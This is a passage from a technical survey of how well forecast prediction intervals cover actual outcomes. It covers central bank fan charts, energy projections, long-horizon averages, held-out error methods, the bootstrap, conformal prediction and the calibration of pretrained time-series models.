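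Forecasters elsewhere did no better. Headline inflation in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada exceeded the average private forecast of a year earlier by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Reifschneider and Tulip's RMSE for US inflation one year ahead is about 1 point, so even the smallest of these errors was more than four times that. The errors are not independent, because the same pandemic and rise in energy prices affected all four economies.

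The RBA explains that its models were estimated on data from a period when supply shocks were small and brief. The models implied that only 1 to 5 percent of a rise in import prices passed through to underlying inflation. The error record covered much the same calm period, so an interval built from it reflected no large inflation errors.

Coverage failed for only some variables. GDP grew by 3.5 percent over the year to June 2022, somewhat less than the RBA had forecast, but this error was much smaller than the one for inflation.

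The forecasts since then have been much closer. GDP grew by 1.0 percent in the year that the RBA's *Annual Review of the Forecasts* (2024) covers, against a forecast of 1.8. For the following year, the RBA's *Annual Forecast Review* (2025) gives these figures:

| Variable | Forecast, November 2024 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, year to June 2025 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Headline inflation, year to September 2025 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
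| Underlying inflation, year to September 2025 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Unemployment rate, September quarter 2025 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

All five outcomes fall inside Tulip and Wallace's 70 percent intervals, most by a wide margin. If the five were independent and the intervals correct, this would happen about 17 percent of the time, so it is little evidence that the intervals are too wide. But Christoffersen's tests of conditional coverage are designed to detect sequences like this one, with one enormous miss followed by several near-hits.

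### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since the mid-1990s. A fan chart is a set of nested intervals, from 10 to 90 percent, shaded more lightly towards the edges. According to Tulip and Wallace, the Bank starts from its forecast errors over the past ten years and assumes a normal distribution. Its policymakers then adjust the width and skewness by judgement, so the fan can be wider on one side of the forecast than on the other.

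The Bank of England's intervals were at first too wide. Wallis (2003), in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts, and the Bank of England's fan charts*, found that the Bank's distributions for the current quarter were about right but that the fans spread out too quickly, so too many outcomes one year ahead fell near the centre. The Bank also put too much weight on the risk of high inflation, which did not occur in the period Wallis studied.

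Excess width is easier to detect in the central intervals. If the Bank's standard deviation is 1.5 times the true one, its 50 percent interval covers 69 percent of outcomes and its 95 percent interval covers 99.7 percent. A few dozen forecasts can be enough to detect the first discrepancy but not the second, so a test of only the 95 percent intervals can easily miss overcoverage.

A likely cause is that inflation became easier to forecast. Britain began targeting inflation in 1992, and a ten-year error record ending in the mid-1990s would have included the more volatile years before that change. The Federal Reserve had the opposite problem in 2007, when it took its error record from two fairly calm decades. In both cases the interval width was about right for the years in the record.

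The Bank's judgement about which side carries more risk may not add much. Reifschneider and Tulip cite work by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld that casts doubt on the accuracy of those judgements. They also cite psychological studies in which people, including experts, regularly give intervals that are too narrow, even after a warning.

### US energy projections

Each year the US Energy Information Administration projects energy prices, production and consumption, often decades ahead. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* shows uncertainty mainly through alternative scenarios, such as high and low oil prices. It attaches no probability to them, so readers can't tell whether the range between the high and low scenarios should contain half of outcomes or nearly all of them.

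Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, built distributions from the errors of past editions and tested them on later outcomes. One was a normal distribution with a standard deviation estimated from past errors, and others used the past errors themselves as the distribution. The study compared these with the published scenarios on a score that, like the interval score, rewards narrow distributions close to the outcome.

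The normal distribution did comparatively well across various energy quantities, and clearly better than the scenarios. This isn't surprising, because there are few past errors at each horizon, and one standard deviation is easier to estimate from them than a whole distribution. Tulip and Wallace's simulation of the RBA's errors is consistent with this. For prices, Kaack and colleagues recommend working with the logarithm of the errors, because an oil price can triple but can't fall by more than 100 percent.

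The normal distribution scored better, but its nominal 95 percent intervals may not cover 95 percent of energy outcomes. A shock such as the 1986 oil price collapse would still fall outside intervals built from data for a calmer period.

### Averages over 10, 25 and 50 years

Pension systems and climate policy need forecasts over decades, usually of an average, such as mean annual GDP growth over the next 25 years. No institution has a long enough record of such forecasts, so researchers test statistical models on historical data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses 136 annual series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries.

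They fitted each model to the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years with a 68 percent interval, moved forward one year and repeated. Four of their six models are:

- independent years, in which each year varies around a fixed average;
- the first-order autoregression;
- the random walk;
- a method by Müller and Watson that uses only the slow cycles in the data and allows for uncertainty about how persistent the series is.

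The first three give normal intervals. The table shows the median actual coverage across series, in percent. The first group contains variables that plausibly return to an average, such as growth, inflation and share returns. The second contains persistent variables, such as interest rates and real exchange rates.

| Model | First group, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Second group, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
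|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50 | 42 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Autoregression | 70 | 66 | 54 | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| Müller and Watson | 73 | 67 | 58 | 56 | 39 | 33 |
| Random walk | 95 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 72 | 78 |

The first model fails because it treats years as independent, but good and bad years come in runs. If 60 percent of each year's deviation carries over to the next, roughly the figure for inflation in these data, the average over a long period has about twice the standard deviation that the model's formula gives. A nominal 68 percent interval then covers about 38 percent of outcomes.

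In the first group, the random walk's intervals are too wide. They are typically 6.6 times as wide as those of the independent-years model at 10 years and 14 times as wide at 25. For the persistent variables, the random walk has the best median coverage, although half of its individual coverage rates at 25 years are below 39 percent or above 84 percent.

Lunsford and West also computed interval scores. In the first group, the autoregression's intervals were typically about 40 percent wider than those of the independent-years model at 10 years, but the two models' scores were almost the same. The random walk's scores were about three times as high. Lunsford and West conclude that some models are reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none is at 50.

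They also describe a test by Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2020) of three methods on daily data, where a long horizon means many days ahead. The results for 90 percent intervals were mixed, and coverage was more accurate at shorter horizons.

### How much can so few outcomes tell?

For GDP growth, there are 93 forecasts of a 10-year average for each country, 78 of a 25-year average and 53 of a 50-year average. But successive averages overlap almost entirely, and the data contain at most 10 non-overlapping periods of 10 years, 4 of 25 years and 2 of 50 years.

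If the 68 percent intervals were exactly right and only these separate periods counted, the standard error of measured coverage would be 15 percentage points with 10 outcomes, 23 with 4 and 33 with 2. With two outcomes, measured coverage can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and the intervals would cover both outcomes almost half the time.

Chance alone can therefore explain much of the variation between series. With 10 independent outcomes, about half of all measured rates would fall between 58 and 78 percent even for a perfect interval. For the autoregression in the first group, the middle half of the measured rates was between 61 and 80 percent.

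The series from many countries provide less evidence than the same number of independent series would, because wars, depressions and the inflation of the 1970s affected most of the countries together. Each median in the first group is also calculated from 184 coverage rates that include every series twice, once with a fixed 48-year fitting period and once with a growing one.

The shortage of outcomes is also why Lunsford and West tested 68 percent intervals. With 10 independent outcomes, correct 95 percent intervals have no misses 60 percent of the time, and intervals with a true coverage of 85 percent have none 20 percent of the time. Telling the two apart reliably at a 10-year horizon would require several more centuries of data.

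## Ways to widen or replace the interval

A forecaster who expects undercoverage can adjust the interval before publishing it. The mildest remedies keep the normal multiplier and change only the standard deviation. Others replace the normal distribution with the distribution of past errors, average the limits of several models, or adjust the limits after each outcome. Gardner's Chebyshev interval and Bayesian simulation of parameters also widen the interval, but both are still based on errors from the fitting data.

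### Measuring sigma_h on held-out data

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, measure the spread of h-step errors on observations that the model has not yet seen:

1. Fit the model to the first 30 observations (or another fixed number, called the window) and forecast h steps ahead.
2. Record the forecast error.
3. Move the window forward by one observation, refit the model and forecast again, until the data run out.
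4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the recorded errors.
5. Fit the model to the latest 30 observations, forecast h steps ahead, add the mean error, and go 1.96 standard deviations in each direction.

With 120 observations and a window of 30, this gives 90 one-step errors and 81 ten-step errors. These errors reflect mistakes in the coefficients and the choice of model as well as the shocks, so the procedure doesn't need a formula for the shock weights. It works with any forecasting method, including human judgement, so institutions can build intervals from their own past errors. Adding the mean error in step 5 also removes a constant bias.

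The window has to stay the same length. If it grew, the early errors would come from more poorly estimated models than the later ones, and their spread would not match that of the next error. As a result, the final forecast uses only 30 of the 120 observations. By the regression formula, this makes the one-step error about 2 percent larger for a model with two coefficients, but 16 percent larger for one with 16, such as monthly Holt-Winters. Windows of 20 to 30 worked well in Lee and Scholtes's simulations with 120 observations, but their models had few coefficients.

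Estimates of the error standard deviation are noisy at long horizons because successive errors share most of their shocks. For a random walk, 81 ten-step errors estimate the standard deviation about as precisely as 12 independent ones would. The estimate of sigma_10 is then typically wrong by about 20 percent, compared with 7 percent for sigma_1. This alone reduces the coverage of a nominal 95 percent interval ten steps ahead to about 93 percent.

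Chatfield warns that the measured values may not rise with the horizon. He suggests averaging them over neighbouring horizons, though he knew of no published advice on how to do so. A forecaster with many series can pool them, as Castle and colleagues did when they chose one widening factor for each frequency in M4. They also took the multiplier from the t distribution and, for quarterly, monthly and weekly data, averaged the standard errors from models in logs and in levels. The new intervals had an average interval score of 13.1, compared with 15.2 for the ones they had submitted. Part of that gain comes from targeting 95 percent coverage instead of 90.

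### Limits from ranked errors

The held-out errors can also supply the interval's limits directly, without assuming a normal distribution. Chatfield reports that Williams and Goodman proposed this in 1971. They split a series in two, fitted a model to the first part and forecast the second, then repeatedly moved one observation into the first part and refitted the model. For monthly numbers of business telephone lines in service, the forecast errors were closer to a gamma distribution, which is skewed, than to a normal one. They therefore took the limits from the percentiles of the errors, with promising results. Few forecasters followed them, presumably because refitting a model so many times was too much for the computers of the early 1970s.

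Lee and Scholtes tested a version with a fixed window. With 90 one-step errors sorted from lowest to highest, the 80 percent interval runs from the forecast plus the 10th error to the forecast plus the 82nd. The 95 percent interval uses the 3rd and 88th errors, so only three errors on each side determine its limits.

The table shows results for nominal 80 percent intervals, averaged over 1,000 simulated series of 120 observations. "Formula" is the usual normal interval from the fitted model, and the other two methods use held-out errors. The autoregression carries over 85 percent of each deviation to the next step.

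| Case | Formula, 1 step | Held-out, normal, 1 step | Held-out, ranked, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Held-out, normal, 10 steps | Held-out, ranked, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, normal shocks | 78.7 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| Right model, exponential shocks | 89.1 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Random walk fitted to an autoregression | 79.6 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 91.6 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
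| Autoregression fitted to a random walk | 78.3 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| Forecast biased by one sigma | 59.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 74.1 |

Held-out errors help when the model is wrong or the shocks are not normal, but add nothing otherwise. Across these cases, coverage ranges from 59 to 92 percent for the formula intervals and from 71 to 78 percent for the ranked intervals. Held-out errors also narrow the interval when the formula makes it too wide, as happens when a random walk is fitted to a series that returns to its average. At ten steps, no method reaches 80 percent coverage in any other case, and the held-out intervals fall short in this one too.

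A forecaster can easily choose the wrong one of these two models. In Lee and Scholtes's simulations, a standard test failed to rule out a random walk for about 70 percent of the autoregressions.

They also tried nine real exchange rates (exchange rates adjusted for inflation) against the US dollar, using monthly data from 1974. Economists disagree about whether such series return to an average. Coverage of the formula intervals varied a lot between countries and depended heavily on whether the forecaster chose an autoregression or a random walk, while coverage of the held-out intervals was much the same with either model. The held-out intervals had their advantage at longer horizons. One month ahead, with the autoregression, nominal 95 percent intervals of all three kinds covered about 94 percent of outcomes on average across the nine currencies.

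Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons up to ten steps, and differencing any series that does not return to an average. The 120-observation minimum rules out most yearly series, which had the worst undercoverage in the M competitions. The intervals also have the same width in calm and turbulent periods, and Christoffersen's test rejected them for a few of the currencies at some nominal levels.

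### Resampling the residuals

The bootstrap needs only the one-step residuals, whereas ranking errors requires a separate set of held-out errors for every horizon. To simulate one possible future h steps ahead, the forecaster draws h residuals at random, with replacement, and feeds them through the fitted model as the next h shocks. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated values at each date are the limits of a 95 percent interval. Resampling the observations themselves would make no sense, because their order matters.

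For the shop's naive method, the residuals are the eight monthly changes, which range from −8 to +7. One step ahead, the simulated value can't fall by more than 8 or rise by more than 7, so the interval for October is 96 to 111, compared with 94 to 114 from the normal formula. If the monthly changes are independent, the next one has a 7 in 9 chance of lying between the smallest and largest of the previous eight, so the nominal 95 percent interval covers 78 percent of outcomes. Three steps ahead, the simulation adds three random changes, which gives many more possible totals, and the December interval is 88 to 120, compared with 87 to 121 from the normal formula.

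The bootstrap reproduces skewness and heavy tails if the residuals contain them, but it can't produce a shock larger than any in the sample, and every fault of the fitted model carries over to the intervals. The simulated shocks are also too small, like the residuals, unless the forecaster rescales them or also simulates the uncertainty in the coefficients. Chatfield cites a 1995 study by Meade and Islam that compared three ways of building intervals for growth curves, which model quantities that rise and then level off, and found the bootstrap intervals "far too narrow". Chatfield suspects that such failures are more common than the literature suggests, because people tend not to publish them.

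### Averaging the limits of several models

According to Wang and colleagues, the second-placed M4 entry, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, used a very simple method for its intervals, whose coverage was close to 95 percent. The entry averaged the 95 percent limits from the naive method, the seasonal naive method and Theta, weighting them equally. For example, intervals of 80 to 120, 90 to 118 and 94 to 122 would give 88 to 120. The point forecasts came from a more elaborate combination, with weights that depended on features of each series.

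The averaged interval is always as wide as the average of the individual intervals, so this method adds no width when the models disagree. Suppose three models forecast 90, 100 and 110, each with an error standard deviation of 10. Averaging their 95 percent limits gives 100 ± 19.6. If one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be that one, this interval covers 87 percent of outcomes. Draper's approach to the oil forecasts adds the variance between models to the variance within them. In this example, that gives a standard deviation of 12.9 and an interval of roughly 100 ± 25.

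Averaging probably did so well partly because the faults of the three methods offset each other. Theta's intervals were too narrow in the later rerun of M4, while the naive method's are too wide for many series because they widen with √h even when the series returns to an average. These faults may not offset each other on other data. The same reservation applies to Gardner's Chebyshev interval.

Wang and colleagues replaced the equal weights with weights chosen for each series. They generated 80,000 artificial series, computed 42 features of each (such as its length and the strength of its trend), and estimated how each forecasting method's interval score depends on those features. For a new series, methods with better predicted scores get more weight and the worst are left out. On the M4 data, this combination beat the individual methods and a weighted combination of all of them. The approach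 requires a large collection of artificial series that resembles the real ones, so it suits a company with thousands of products better than a forecaster with one series.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also sets limits from ranked past errors, but it guarantees coverage if the old and new errors are equally likely to occur in any order. Suppose a forecaster has 99 errors on held-out data and ranks them by absolute size. The 90 percent interval is the new forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest error. Under that condition, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the interval.

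The argument does not require normal errors, a correct model or a long series. The forecaster ranks the n past errors by absolute value, from smallest to largest, then multiplies n + 1 by the nominal coverage and rounds up. The error with that rank sets the half-width of the interval. For 95 percent coverage and 19 errors, this is the largest error. With fewer than 19, no finite interval has the 95 percent guarantee. The shop has eight errors from its naive method, with a largest absolute value of 8, so its interval for October is 96 to 112, and the highest coverage the shop can claim for it is 8/9, or 89 percent.

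In a time series, however, the possible orderings of the errors are usually not equally likely. If sales have become more volatile, the newest error is more likely to be among the largest. Consecutive errors from forecasts several steps ahead share shocks, so a large error tends to follow another large one. After a structural change, the old errors may be of little use for predicting the new ones.

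One response is to give recent errors more weight. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, test a version in which each error counts 1 percent less than the next, so its weight halves in about 69 steps. Another response is to correct the interval as outcomes arrive. The forecaster keeps a running margin, widens it after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit:

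new margin = old margin + η × (1 if the outcome missed, 0 if not, minus the nominal miss rate).

With a nominal coverage of 90 percent and η = 0.2, a miss adds 0.18 to the margin and a hit subtracts 0.02. The margin therefore stays level on average only if there are nine hits for every miss. If misses are more frequent, the margin grows until they fall to that rate.

This gives a guarantee without any assumption about the order of the errors. The total change in the margin is η times the excess number of misses. If no error ever exceeds some size b, the margin can't grow much beyond b, because no outcome would then miss, so the excess number of misses can't keep growing either. For forecasts h steps ahead over T time steps, Wang and Hyndman show that the gap between actual and nominal coverage is at most

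(b + ηh) / (η × (T − h)).

The gap shrinks to zero as T grows, but slowly. If η is 1 percent of b, close to the setting in their experiments, the bound for one-step forecasts over 5,000 steps is 2 percentage points. For forecasts 12 months ahead over 152 months, it is 80 points, which is practically no guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so long runs of misses can still occur if later intervals cover often enough to offset them.

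### Correcting the limits several steps ahead

Most conformal methods for time series are designed for one-step-ahead forecasts. At longer horizons they correct the interval late, because a forecast made today for twelve months ahead can't be checked until those twelve months have passed. Wang and Hyndman's own method, AcMCP, therefore adds two terms to the running margin. The first reacts more strongly as excess misses accumulate. The second uses the correlation between errors. Wang and Hyndman show that the errors of the best possible h-step forecasts are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart, so this term estimates the likely size of the next h-step error from past errors and from forecast errors at shorter horizons.

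The first test of AcMCP used 5,000 simulated values from a second-order autoregression with normal shocks, where the usual normal interval is close to ideal. Average coverage of its nominal 90 percent intervals was between 89.9 and 90.0 percent at one, two and three steps. Over stretches of 500 steps, its coverage also stayed closer to 90 percent than that of the fitted model's own intervals. Based on the autoregression's coefficients, the narrowest correct intervals have widths of 3.29, 4.21 and 4.24 at the three horizons, while AcMCP's widths were 3.55, 4.68 and 4.68. AcMCP's intervals were therefore 8 to 11 percent wider because it does not rely on the model.

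Coverage was between 89 and 95 percent for forecasts of daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, one to seven days ahead. The model's own normal intervals covered well above 90 percent of outcomes and were much wider than the others over the first four days. Simpler conformal methods covered too few outcomes after September 2014. The forecasts used the actual temperature on each future day, which would not be known in practice, so the errors are smaller than a real forecaster's would be.

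The hardest test was forecasting monthly spending on eating out in Victoria up to twelve months ahead. It used 20 years of data for fitting and five for the first set of errors. The table compares AcMCP with a simpler adaptive method, which adjusts the nominal level rather than the margin after each outcome. Widths are in millions of Australian dollars.

| Months ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
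| Simple adaptive method, coverage (%) | 85.6 | 80.5 | 36.4 | 32.1 | 69.9 |
| AcMCP, coverage (%) | 88.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| Simple adaptive method, average width | 77 | 104 | 29 | 20 | 102 |
| AcMCP, average width | 66 | 112 | 178 | 194 | 234 |

The simpler method's coverage collapsed at six and nine months, probably in part because of its step size. For this comparison, Wang and Hyndman chose a step size that would make the method's coverage vary over time as much as AcMCP's did. With the ordinary step size, its coverage declined only gradually, though it was still too low beyond five months.

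AcMCP kept its coverage near 90 percent, but its intervals were very wide. At twelve months the average width was 336 million, five times the width at one month. For a random walk, the twelve-month interval would be 3.5 times as wide as the one-month interval. AcMCP's coverage at seven months also fell to 73 percent in the worst stretch of the test period. At long horizons the method has less evidence, which arrives later, and the upper limit on its coverage error grows with the horizon.

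### Pretrained models that forecast percentiles

Pretrained neural networks such as TimesFM-3, which Ebrahim and colleagues tested, forecast percentiles directly, so they don't need a formula for sigma_h. An 80 percent interval runs from the model's 10th percentile to its 90th.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on six collections of real series, including hourly review counts, daily sales and monthly patent numbers. They compared the share of outcomes below each of nine forecast percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, with the nominal share. The average gap was close to or below 5 percentage points on every collection except patents, where all methods did badly and the intervals were too narrow. Automatically chosen ARIMA models had larger gaps, and their intervals were consistently too wide.

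Adler and colleagues looked only at intervals of up to 80 percent, mostly on long series, which may explain why their results seem to contradict those of M4, where ARIMA intervals were too narrow. Heavy-tailed errors make normal intervals too wide at those levels, even when the 95 percent interval is about right. In an experiment that supports this explanation, they kept the pretrained networks but retrained the final layer to produce a normal distribution, a t distribution, a mixture of distributions or a set of percentiles. The normal version's intervals were consistently too wide and usually had the largest gaps, while the other three versions were about equally good.

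The same models produced intervals that were too narrow when they had to forecast far ahead in blocks. A network that can forecast only 16 steps at once reaches step 64 by treating its own forecasts as data, so its intervals leave out some of the uncertainty in those forecasts. With one common way of doing this, actual coverage was often more than 15 percentage points below nominal for blocks of 16 or 32 steps. Networks that forecast the whole period at once did not have this problem.

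*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports less favourable results from a larger test of 14 models on 55 real datasets. The average gap over the nine percentiles, pooled across all horizons, was between 5 and 15 points, depending on the model. Measuring each horizon separately made the gap about 40 percent larger, because pooling cancels out opposite calibration errors at different horizons. Nominal 80 percent intervals from one model, Sundial, covered only 40 percent of outcomes.

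Other models do much better. The paper that introduces *$t_0$* (2026) reports that, over 97 forecasting tasks, the share of outcomes below each of the model's eleven percentiles was within 1.4 percentage points of nominal. Its intervals covered slightly too few outcomes, by at most 2.8 points (1.4 at each limit). These figures are also pooled, so the gaps at single horizons could be larger.

Most of these tests stop at the 90th percentile, but *Chronos-2* (2026) compares 90, 95 and 98 percent intervals from several pretrained models on three benchmarks. The model it describes, also called Chronos-2, was best in 23 of 24 comparisons of coverage error and interval score. But on one set of daily traffic data from Seattle, its nominal 90 percent intervals covered only 77 percent of outcomes.

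A forecaster can correct such intervals without retraining the network. If only 80 percent of past outcomes fell below the model's 90th percentile, the forecaster finds the higher percentile that 90 percent of them fell below and uses that instead. On the Seattle data, a correction estimated from the earliest forecasts raised coverage of the later ones from 77 to 91 percent. Across all the models, the same correction reduced the average pooled gap by 37 percent, but the gap at individual horizons by only 19 percent. A single correction moves every horizon in the same direction, so it can't fix intervals that are too wide at one horizon and too narrow at another. Estimating the correction from forecasts on random dates instead of the earliest ones reduced the pooled gap by 67 percent, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from changes over time.

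With a pretrained model, a forecaster also doesn't have to split a short series between fitting the model and measuring its held-out errors. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) points out that a network that needs no fitting leaves most of the data free for setting conformal limits. With 40 observations and a one-step horizon, a forecaster could use 20 as the model's starting history and have 20 errors left, just enough for a 95 percent interval.

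### Stating a lower probability

The simplest option is to keep the normal interval but state a lower coverage level. Chatfield generally prefers the theoretical formula because the alternatives are more complicated and often not worth the effort. However, he would use 90 or perhaps 80 percent intervals instead of 95 to avoid problems in the tails. He adds that a realistically wide 95 percent interval may be too wide to be of much practical use. He also recommends telling users that the interval assumes the future will be like the past and the errors are roughly symmetric.

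Chatfield reports that Granger suggested 50 percent intervals in 1996 because outliers and wrong assumptions affect them less. Their limits lie close to the centre of the distribution, where even a short series has plenty of data. Chatfield considers such intervals undesirable because a future value has only an even chance of falling inside them.

Lowering the nominal level does not bring actual coverage closer to it if the standard deviation is too small. If the true sigma_h is 1.56 times the value in the formula, as Gardner's results would imply for normal errors, coverage is 16 to 21 percentage points too low at nominal levels of 50, 80, 90 and 95 percent. Misses do become less frequent relative to the nominal rate as the level falls. They are four times as common as the nominal level implies at 95 percent, twice as common at 80 percent, and a third more common at 50 percent.

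Heavy tails don't justify a lower coverage level either if the interval uses the standard deviation, because they distort coverage more at 50 and 80 percent than at 95. Granger's case for a lower level is stronger when the interval is based on ranked errors. A few outliers hardly change the range of the middle half of the errors, but the 2.5th percentile of 80 errors depends on the two or three lowest.

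The main objection to giving only an 80 percent interval is that many users need the tails. If a lost sale costs a shop nine times as much as an unsold unit, the shop should stock up to the 90th percentile of demand, which is the upper limit of an 80 percent interval. If a lost sale costs 39 times as much, as it might for a vital medicine, the shop needs the 97.5th percentile, the upper limit of a 95 percent interval. A user who has only the 80 percent interval could multiply its margin by 1.96/1.28, or about 1.5, but this assumes a normal distribution in the tails, where the forecaster wanted to avoid that assumption.
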